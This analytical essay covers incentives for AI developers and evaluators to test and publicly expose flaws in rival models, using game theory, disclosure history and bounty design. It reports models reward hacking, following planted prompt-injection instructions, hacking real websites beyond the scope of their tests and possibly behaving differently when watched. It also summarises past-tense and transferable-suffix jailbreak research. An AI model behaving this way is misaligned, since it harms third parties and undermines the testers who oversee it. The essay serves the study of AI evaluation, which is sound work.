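| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Google has one of the worst results on the first test and the best on the second, though with different models, so a customer who saw only one test could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Small gaps also deserve caution, since Gray Swan's own announcement gives the lowest reward-hacking rate as 0.7% and lists slightly different OpenAI models. But only a very unusual test would report 50.9% for a model whose real rate is 5%.

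A ranking also shifts the balance from spillover toward diversion. A report that one model is dangerous may put readers off all of them, whereas a ranking shows them which model to buy instead. Highly ranked developers get most of the benefit without paying for the test or provoking a rival. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes for a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

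Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it earns money from private evaluations for AI developers. It also sells security monitoring, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models being ranked. OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first for reward hacking.

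None of this shows that the results are biased. Nvidia's model came last in the prompt injection test, which suggests that the test did not favour Nvidia. Still, the tracker only roughly fits the description of an evaluator that no developer pays. Other testers would need to reproduce the main results before anyone could rule out an unconscious preference for the developers Gray Swan knows best.

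### The state as evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it does need their cooperation to test models before release or with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. A developer could therefore still punish an embarrassing report by withdrawing access, although it might hesitate to offend a government. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may also want to avoid a quarrel.

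Two testing accidents in July 2026 suggest who tells the public when something goes wrong. In one, the security firm Irregular was running hacking exercises for OpenAI in an environment it had accidentally left connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 4 August.

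ITPro traced accidents at Anthropic and Meta to misconfigurations at Irregular as well. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. So developers made both dated announcements. Irregular may have been bound by confidentiality, or may have preferred to leave the announcements to its clients because the mistake was Irregular's. It did plan to publish a paper on how to run such tests safely.

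In the other accident, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise but hadn't clearly told them how they could use it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained them within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI's notice the next day linked to AISI's own account of the accident, so readers could compare the two.

AISI had identified 19 incidents, of which only two involved an OpenAI model. OpenAI said that the rest came from "another lab" and didn't name it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably responsible for at least some of them, since *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes it attempting unauthorised hacking during an AISI test. OpenAI passed up an easy chance to name a competitor. It may have been respecting AISI's confidentiality, but its silence is also consistent with hoping that competitors would do the same for it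 in future.

### What protects a tester who has no invitation

An independent researcher who uses an ordinary account has to accept the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues point out that these terms can forbid the kinds of prompts a safety tester needs. The developer can close the account of a tester who breaks the terms, or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings.

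American law only partly protects these researchers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it is unclear how far it covers someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice without breaking into anything.

One of Musk's companies has already sued a critic over similar research. In 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports about hate speech on the site. X said the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024, a federal judge in California concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech and dismissed the case, a decision X appealed.

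Even a lawsuit that fails can deter the next researcher. If a test costs 5 and carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs 100 to defend, its expected cost doubles. A large company can absorb that more easily than a university group. Downloadable weights remove the risk of losing an account, which may be another reason uninvited testers often choose open-weight models.

An evaluator inside a developer has permission to test, but a promise not to sue outside researchers wouldn't release it from its own confidentiality agreement. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access, and independent control of findings.

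### Auditors that factories couldn't choose

Some of these problems come from letting companies choose and pay their own examiners. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can do neither. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

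Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory normally hired its own. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

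Under the usual system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the improvement among the worst polluters.

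In the AI example, random assignment and central payment would remove most of the 27 in future contracts that an honest evaluator puts at risk. Back-checks would also discourage laziness. But the researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

AI would be a harder case. A technician can check a chimney's dust reading by measuring again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about what counts as deception. Few organisations can examine a frontier model's training, so random assignment might mean choosing from a pool of only four. The Gujarat regulator could also penalise a factory that failed, whereas an AI evaluator without a regulator to enforce its findings must rely on customers to respond to a bad result.

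### Paying evaluators to stay alert

Bova, Di Stefano and Han's *Both Eyes Open* argues against paying evaluators only when they catch an unsafe developer. In its model, governments set safety targets and private evaluators compete to check whether developers meet them. Some evaluators work hard and others don't, and developers learn to adapt to the kind they get.

Paying evaluators for each flaw they catch can drive thorough evaluators out of business and leave the flaws in place. Suppose the government pays 20 per flaw, a thorough evaluation costs 5, and a careless one costs nothing but never finds anything. A developer that expects a thorough evaluator fixes its flaws first, so the evaluator finds nothing and loses 5. A developer with a careless evaluator leaves its flaws in place, and that evaluator breaks even.

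Bounties looked better in the inspection game because the developer couldn't tell whether anyone was testing. Testing is much harder to hide when the evaluator works in the developer's office.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying evaluators every time, except when they miss something they should have caught. With a fee of 20, the thorough evaluator now earns 15 even if there is nothing left to find. The careless one earns 20 if nobody notices the flaw it missed, and nothing if somebody does. Thoroughness pays better when a missed flaw has more than a 25% chance of being discovered. The model isn't based on data, and the threshold might be lower for real evaluators because they also care about their reputations and about safety.

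A developer that could choose its evaluator would still prefer a careless one, so the fee works best when someone else chooses the evaluator, as in Gujarat. For the fee to work, someone also has to find the flaws that the evaluator missed. A government could pay for back-checks, but users, trackers like Gray Swan's and rival developers could also find some of these flaws. A rival that published one would then put at risk the reputations of both the developer and the evaluator who had passed the model.

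## How does exposure turn into retaliation and escalation?

A developer exposed by a rival can retaliate by publishing flaws in the rival's model. The rival loses customers, and the public learns something about a second model. The developer can also close the rival's accounts, sue it, or pay for political campaigns that would hurt it. These responses can do just as much damage without informing the public, and if they scare the rival out of testing, the public ends up knowing less.

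Developers have cut each other off, gone to court and spent money on politics, which gives some idea of what retaliation would look like. But there is no public case of a frontier developer doing any of these things because a rival had published a flaw.

### Cutting off a rival's access

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

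OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that these comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and requests involving self-harm and child sexual abuse. Some of what Anthropic stopped was therefore close to safety testing. Anthropic said it would still allow access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", but didn't say whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic's access in return.

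The cut-off came four weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of that summer's joint tests, so it can't have been a reply to them. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* found the collaboration intriguing because the cut-off had come first. Competition is a better explanation. In June, Anthropic had withdrawn most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to be "selling Claude to OpenAI".

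OpenAI made a similar move against Cursor, another coding tool, a year later. SpaceX had agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to the reporters Shah and Kalia. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the last day.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company cancelled Cursor's contract because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites earlier broken contracts by Musk's companies and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, but no access to future models such as Astra.

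OpenAI did not mention any published flaw in its models. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

Both companies could point to contract terms, but a company that wanted revenge could point to the same terms. If a developer published a flaw in a rival's model and lost its access a month later, it would probably conclude that the rival was punishing it and might retaliate, even if the rival's lawyers had started planning the move before the report.

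### Courts and campaign money

A developer that suspects a rival of secretly paying for criticism can also use the courts to find out. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to small non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, and asked about any links with him. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the critics. Both groups said Musk wasn't funding them. OpenAI could easily afford the inquiry, but a group with a handful of staff had to find a lawyer to respond to it.

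A developer could also retaliate more slowly, by funding a campaign for a law that would fall mainly on its rival, and its motive would be hard to prove. People and companies in the AI industry already fund opposing political groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes many state AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports such rules. The two sides disagree about regulation, and there is no sign that an exposure prompted either to spend.

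### How one mistake becomes a feud

The earlier calculation of what keeps developers silent assumed that a single exposure leads to mutual exposure forever. Tit-for-tat is a milder rule, under which each developer copies the other's move from the previous round. If a developer exposes its rival once and then stays silent, the rival exposes it once in return and then goes silent too.

Suppose A and B both follow this rule and have been silent for years. Then A wrongly blames B for a university's report and publishes a flaw in B's model. The illustrative payoffs are the same as before.

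| Round | Who exposes, without forgiveness | A earns | B earns | Who exposes, if A forgives in round 3 | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, by mistake | 130 | 40 | A, by mistake | 130 | 40 |
| 2 | B | 40 | 130 | B | 40 | 130 |
| 3 | A | 130 | 40 | Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 130 | Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | A | 130 | 40 | Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | B | 40 | 130 | Nobody | 100 | 100 |
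| Total | | 510 | 510 | | 570 | 570 |

Without forgiveness, each developer averages 85 per round instead of 100, and nothing in the rule ends the feud. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* calls this a "death spiral". If A made a second mistake by publishing in round 4, when it should have been silent, both developers would expose each other in that round. Each would then keep copying the other and earn 70 per round.

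Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by letting some exposures pass, chosen at random. If B forgives too many, though, A can expose it for profit. Suppose B forgives a share q of exposures. When A exposes B, it gains 30 at once. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs A 60, and A gives that loss the weight δ. Exposing B therefore doesn't pay as long as:

30 ≤ 60δ(1 − q), so q ≤ 1 − 30/(60δ)

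*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) gives this standard limit as 1 − c/(δb), where c is what a player gives up by cooperating (30) and b is what it gains when the other player cooperates (60). B can forgive up to half of all exposures if δ is close to 1, and up to 44% if δ is 0.9.

If each company has a 44% chance of forgiving an exposure, a mistaken exposure leads to 1.25 retaliations on average. The two companies lose a combined 30 from each exposure, so they lose about 68 over the whole episode. Without forgiveness, they lose 30 in every round for as long as the race lasts.

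Developers could forgive even more if exposure were less profitable. With a spillover of 35, an exposer would gain only 5, and B could forgive about 91% of exposures when δ is 0.9. This figure assumes that both companies judge a policy by its results over many rounds. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* also considers players who compare only their most recent payoffs, and for them the limit on forgiveness is one half, no matter how valuable cooperation is. A developer that judged its policy by last quarter's sales would face much the same limit.

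It matters that B forgives at random. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two offences in a row, is also more forgiving of accidents, according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*. But if B used this rule, a rival that worked it out could expose B every other round without punishment, averaging 115 while B averaged 70. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), the randomness in generous tit-for-tat avoids this trade-off between generosity and protection from exploitation.

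A developer that realises it blamed the wrong company can accept the retaliation and stay silent afterwards, which would produce the right-hand half of the table every time, not just by luck. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) calls this contrition. It found that generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to mistakes, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

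Contrition doesn't help if A never learns who was behind the report. If A does learn, it could also publish a retraction, but words alone may not be enough. In the simulations of *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, forgiveness survives only if apologies are sincere, which in practice means the apologizer must give something up. A correction as prominent as the original accusation would probably qualify, because it would make the developer's next accusation harder to believe.

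It is a little odd that these feuds last. If B copies A's moves exactly and δ is 0.9, A gains 30 now from each retaliation but loses 54 in the next round, so it would do better not to retaliate. A might still retaliate out of anger, or because it fears that B will mistake restraint for weakness.

A feud of this kind doesn't necessarily harm anyone else. If the published flaws are real, customers learn about one in every round, whereas if the companies forgive each other, both go back to staying silent. The public loses more clearly when the companies retaliate by closing each other's accounts instead of publishing flaws.

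### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft have been publishing flaws in each other's software, on and off, for more than a decade. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' products and Google's own. Its researchers had previously let each maker decide when to publish, but many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish the technical details whether or not a fix existed.

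*Microsoft calls out Google for revealing details of bug* (The Next Web, 2015) describes how Google reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 on 13 October 2014 and published it when the 90-day deadline passed. Microsoft had asked Google to wait two more days, until it released a fix with its regular monthly updates. In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Microsoft's security chief Chris Betz wrote that Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He said it would be wrong for Microsoft's own researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, demand a fix by a certain date, and publish before the fix was ready.

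Microsoft had its own reasons for wanting software makers to decide when flaws are disclosed. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) replied that Microsoft had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when security companies depended on its business and goodwill.

Google kept the deadline but made it more flexible. Google (2015) announced in February that deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or American public holidays, and that a software maker with a fix on the way could have another 14 days. Those extra days would have been enough time to fix the Windows flaw.

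Google continued to disclose flaws in Microsoft's products. In October 2016, it published a Windows flaw ten days after reporting it, before a patch was available, because attackers were already using it (Cluley's *Microsoft: Google has put our customers at potential risk* covers the dispute). Google's Project Zero also published a flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser after Microsoft missed both the 90-day deadline and the extension, as HotHardware's *Google Project Zero Team Exposes Microsoft Edge Browser Exploit* reports.

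Microsoft came closest to retaliating in kind in October 2017, when it published details of a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Discloses Code Execution Flaw in Chrome* confirms that Microsoft had reported the flaw privately on 14 September and waited until Google had fixed it. Microsoft also criticised Google for putting the corrected code in a public repository before Chrome's users received the update, because attackers could have worked out the flaw from the change (summarised in AskWoody's *Microsoft security's unseemly jab at Google*).

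WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Finds Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2017) quotes Microsoft as saying that the public version of Chrome remained vulnerable for nearly a month. Chrome's release notes list the fix on 21 September, a week after Microsoft reported the flaw, so Microsoft seems to have exaggerated. Sophos suspected that Microsoft wanted to point out that Google was criticizing others for faults it shared. Even so, Microsoft followed its own rule and waited for a fix before publishing, and Google paid a $7,500 bounty for the report.

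Project Zero has changed its policy several times since. In 2020, it began holding back details for the full 90 days even if the maker fixed the flaw sooner, so that makers could be thorough and users had time to install the update. Willis (2020) explains that some makers had been "papering over the cracks". Since 2021, Project Zero has published details 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline, while an unfixed flaw still becomes public at 90 days. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several new reports to Apple.

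Makers seem to have become faster at fixing flaws. Some flaws took more than six months to fix around 2014, but by 2019 makers were fixing 97.7% within the deadline. Schoen (2022) calculated the average number of days makers took to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported to them in the next few years.

| Maker | Reported in 2019 | Reported in 2020 | Reported in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
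| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| All makers | 67 | 54 | 52 |

These figures come from the team that set the deadlines, and they cover only 349 flaws. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that researchers' choice of targets could explain some of the changes. The figures also lack a comparison with flaws that nobody threatened to publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, so makers may have achieved part of the improvement by delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

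This looks much more like a stable norm than an escalation. Google's behaviour in one year didn't depend on what Microsoft had done the year before. Google announced the rule in advance and applied it to its own products. It also signed its reports, so Microsoft knew who was responsible. Microsoft complained, sometimes bitterly, but it could avoid most of the harm by fixing flaws on time. When its complaint about the two days had some merit, Google changed the rule for everyone.

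The deadline also makes exposing a rival's flaws less profitable. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws (about 4.5%) while they were still unpatched. Suppose a developer in the two-developer example followed the same policy with the same results, and customers ignored flaws that the rival had fixed. Its gain of 35 from publishing a flaw would shrink to an average of about 1.6, which doesn't cover the 5 it spends on testing. Google paid for the work anyway. One reason may be that Chrome runs on Windows and on Apple's computers, so flaws in rivals' products endanger Google's users too. That reason applies less to AI developers, who depend much less on each other's models.

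### Flaws that attackers can use before a fix

Microsoft argued in 2015 mainly that early publication tells criminals how to attack people who can't yet protect themselves. Betz wrote that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix came out, and that the record was far worse for flaws published early, though he gave no figures. Technical details can be dangerous even after a fix, because many users are slow to install it. For example, ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that hackers were scanning for vulnerable systems among F5 Networks' customers shortly after such details appeared.

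Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. They usually need to combine several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. Attackers also often find the same flaws independently, so secrecy may protect users less than it appears to.

This argument is weaker for AI models because a jailbreak can be a complete attack in a paragraph of text, which someone with no technical skill can copy. The exposer could describe the failure without publishing the text, but then customers would have to take a competitor's word for it. Publishing more detail would make the accusation easier for the public to check, but also make the attack easier for criminals to use. One compromise would be to give the exact prompts only to the developer and a third-party evaluator, who could confirm that they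 work.

AI flaws are also often harder to fix. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, change them and check the result. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, so the developer has no equivalent lines to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the published prompts or add a filter that blocks them, but a slightly different prompt may still work.

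In July 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that rewriting harmful requests as questions about the past raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88% when they allowed 20 attempts at each request. A year later, the past tense was still the most effective disguise in OpenAI's tests of Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that training an older OpenAI model on past-tense examples could stop the trick, but also made the model refuse more harmless questions.

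A published attack may also work on models that the exposer never tested, including its own. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that character strings designed to break small open models often broke commercial ones too. A developer that publishes a jailbreak for a rival's model without trying it on its own could therefore help people jailbreak both.

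When a model runs on the developer's own computers, a new filter protects every user immediately, without the installation that ordinary software fixes require. This doesn't help with weights that people have already downloaded.

The right AI equivalent of 90 days is therefore unclear. The one or two weeks in Musk's plan might be long enough to build a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and check what else has changed. With 90 days, the developer might replace the model before the flaw became public, and the new model might have the same flaw.

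### When the tester is a foreign government

The clearest public exposures of rivals' models have come from the American government. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task. CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

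A government has less reason than a company to worry about free-riding. Suppose one of the five developers in the example is Chinese and the other four are American. An American developer that exposed the Chinese one would receive only a quarter of the 45 in diverted business, but the American government can count all 45 as a gain for American companies. Testing would cost 5. If buyers reacted by distrusting AI in general, the four American companies would also lose 40 to spillover, and the country would gain nothing. If buyers treated Chinese models as a separate product, there would be no spillover and the country would gain 40. A government that expects its own companies to escape the blame therefore has a strong commercial motive to test foreign models.

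CAISI's report also has an obvious bias. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to warn that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. However, anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, and gaps as large as 94% versus 8% are unlikely to come from small choices of method.

Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers are much harder to check because the evidence is in its private records. In February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic was accusing them of misconduct rather than exposing a safety flaw, although it also argued that models copied this way could lack the original's safeguards.

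In the best-known reply, Musk and other critics accused Anthropic of having itself trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The reply embarrassed Anthropic but had no bearing on whether the three Chinese companies had done what Anthropic alleged. In April, the White House made similar accusations about distillation against Chinese companies, and China's foreign ministry rejected them as groundless. By then the dispute was between governments, which can respond with export controls or bans as well as test results.

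China has also accused an American product of being unsafe. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged back doors in Nvidia's H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that they existed. The accusation put pressure on Nvidia, but customers learned little from it because the regulator published no test that outsiders could repeat.

China would find it difficult to respond to CAISI by testing American models. Americans can download many of the leading Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory testing Claude would have to open accounts in someone else's name and send thousands of prompts, which would look a lot like distillation in Anthropic's records. Musk's plan would solve this problem by giving Chinese developers early access to American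 models, but Anthropic might then have to open Claude to companies that it accuses of copying it.

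## What would induce developers to expose each other?

Forcing Anthropic to open Claude to its Chinese rivals would make Claude easier to test, but wouldn't make publishing its flaws more profitable. In the five-developer example, a developer that spends 5 to test a rival's model and publish a flaw ends up 3.75 worse off. Governments, industry bodies or the developers themselves could change some of these numbers, or what the exposed developer stands to lose. The figures in this section are again illustrative.

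### Letting rivals in

Better access mainly lowers the cost of testing. That cost is above 5 for a rival that has to negotiate a contract for months or risk losing its account. It might be much lower if developers had to admit rivals' testers on standard terms. But even if testing were free, the exposer would gain only 1.25 in the five-developer example, and with nine developers it would still lose 4.4.

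OpenAI's terms, like Anthropic's, restrict competitors. They forbid customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. A safety test doesn't obviously break this rule, but a tester that used what it learned to repair its own model might. Developers could remove the doubt by expressly permitting safety tests. If a developer refuses access, a rival usually can't win it in court, because American antitrust law generally lets companies choose whom they deal with. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of any duty to help competitors in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Requiring developers to allow rivals' tests would therefore probably take a new law.

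Fear of distillation is a better reason to refuse access, though limiting the number of requests would reduce the risk. Anthropic's main audit of each model in 2025 took about 52,000 conversational turns. The Chinese developers that it accused of distillation allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges. A limit of 100,000 requests would leave enough room for such an audit and be less than 1% of the alleged total.

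However, even a small number of answers can be valuable. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues improved an open model's reasoning by training it on just 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Those solutions included the Google model's reasoning. A developer can hide its model's reasoning from testers, but this makes deception harder to find and the test less useful.

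Mint reported that a draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would ban keeping data. The ban would limit copying but make a published flaw hard to prove. The companies could instead leave a sealed copy of the test records with a third-party evaluator, which would open it only if the tested developer disputed the finding.

Testing also reveals the tester's prompts to the tested developer, because they pass through its computers. The developer can collect them and train its next model to pass. It could also recognise the tester's account and give it a more cautious version of the model than customers get, much as Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests. A law on access would therefore need to let testers repeat some tests through ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify as theirs.

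### Paying for flaws

A bounty could make up the exposer's loss. If a developer already knows that a rival's model has a flaw, and nobody else will publish it, exposure becomes profitable once the bounty exceeds 3.75. If another developer might publish it, the bounty needs to be at least 5. Otherwise each would rather wait, since a bystander gains 1.25 without doing any work.

A developer that has to look for flaws needs a much larger reward, because most of its tests may find nothing. In the two-developer inspection game, the flaw remained in one release in seven. For that rate to hold with five developers, a tester has to break even when one test in seven finds a flaw. Seven tests cost 35 and the one flaw brings in 1.25 of business, so the bounty has to supply the other 33.75.

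The bounty has to rise as models get safer.

| Share of releases with the flaw | Cost of tests for each flaw found | Bounty needed for each confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 8.75 |
| 1 in 7 | 35 | 33.75 |
| 1 in 14 | 70 | 68.75 |
| 1 in 50 | 250 | 248.75 |

As in the two-developer game, testing one release in five is enough to make the tested developer indifferent between fixing the flaw and leaving it, so the bounty fund pays out in only about one release in 35 (1/7 × 1/5), an average of just under 1 per release. If the exposed developer paid the bounty, it would lose 93.75 instead of 60, and the tester would need to test only 13% of releases.

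An evaluator with a steady income would cost about as much as a bounty and get the flaw fixed every time, but someone would have to check that the evaluator was working. A bounty doesn't require this check, because testers who do no work aren't paid.

The 33.75 figure assumes that only one rival tests each model. If all four competed for the bounty and were equally likely to claim it, each would pay 5 for a 1 in 28 chance of winning (1/7 × 1/4). The bounty would then have to be 140 to make testing worthwhile for all of them. The 1.25 of extra business each would gain doesn't affect this calculation because they would get it whoever published. The four would also spend a total of 20 to find a flaw that one rival could have found for 5.

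Assigning one tester to each model avoids this waste. It also stops free-riding, because the assigned developer can't wait for another developer to do the work. If a flaw emerges later, everyone knows who should have found it, and that tester could lose a fee, as Bova and colleagues recommend for evaluators. An assigned tester may provoke less retaliation, since it didn't choose its target.

Two developers shouldn't be assigned to test each other, because each could go easy on the other and expect the same in return. A neutral body could instead arrange the five developers in a random circle, have each test the next, and change the order every round. Developers could still trade favours over several rounds, but that would be more complicated.

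Several testers will find flaws that one would miss. Two independent testers that each catch 80% of flaws will together catch 96%, for twice the cost. Giving each rival a different subject might be more efficient. For example, one could test for deception while another tests whether the model helps with biological weapons. This would keep some of the variety that Musk wants from seven or eight separate teams.

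Bounties also attract people who have found nothing important. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty programme in January 2026. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports the programme received in 2025 described a real security flaw, and AI had made plausible but worthless reports easy to produce.

A developer is also tempted to damage a competitor. In the earlier example of an unreliable test, a rival that tried five versions of the test on 100 models and reported any failure would make about 77 accusations instead of 38, and 47 of them would be false instead of 14. A bounty for each accusation would reward this practice. Paying only for flaws that an independent tester confirms would remove most of the false claims, but somebody would have to pay the tester.

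A refundable deposit would discourage claims that are unlikely to be confirmed. If the bounty is 33.75, a claim with a 10% chance of confirmation is worth about 3.4 on average. If the claimant also had to deposit 5 and lost it whenever the claim failed, the expected loss of 4.5 would make the claim unprofitable. The deposit might also deter a small research group with an honest but uncertain finding, so it would make sense to require larger deposits from large developers.

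A third problem is that if every flaw earns the same bounty, testers will look for trivial flaws that are easy to find. Two developers could cheat a public fund by leaving harmless flaws in their own models for each other to report. This wouldn't work if the exposed developer paid the bounty, because the two would only be passing money between themselves. If the bounty instead depends on how serious the flaw is, someone has to judge that, and developers will argue about the judgments.

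Developers already pay people to find flaws in their own models. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. But participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the programme could help OpenAI fix its model without making any flaws public. No programme seems to pay one frontier developer for publishing a flaw in another's model.

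### What happens after a written warning?

Musk expects the courts to do much of the work. Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". (Ehsan doesn't say where he said it, and the remark is missing from the abridged transcript of his September talk that 李 published.)

Negligence law partly supports him. American courts ask, among other things, whether a company took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's version of the test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

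Suppose a flaw could cause harm of 400 and costs 12 to fix. If the developer reasonably believes that the chance of harm is 2%, the expected harm is 8, which is less than the cost of the fix, so leaving the flaw isn't negligent under Hand's formula. If a rival then sends good written evidence that the chance is 5%, the expected harm rises to 20. A developer that still leaves the flaw is negligent, and the written warning helps to prove that it knew the risk.

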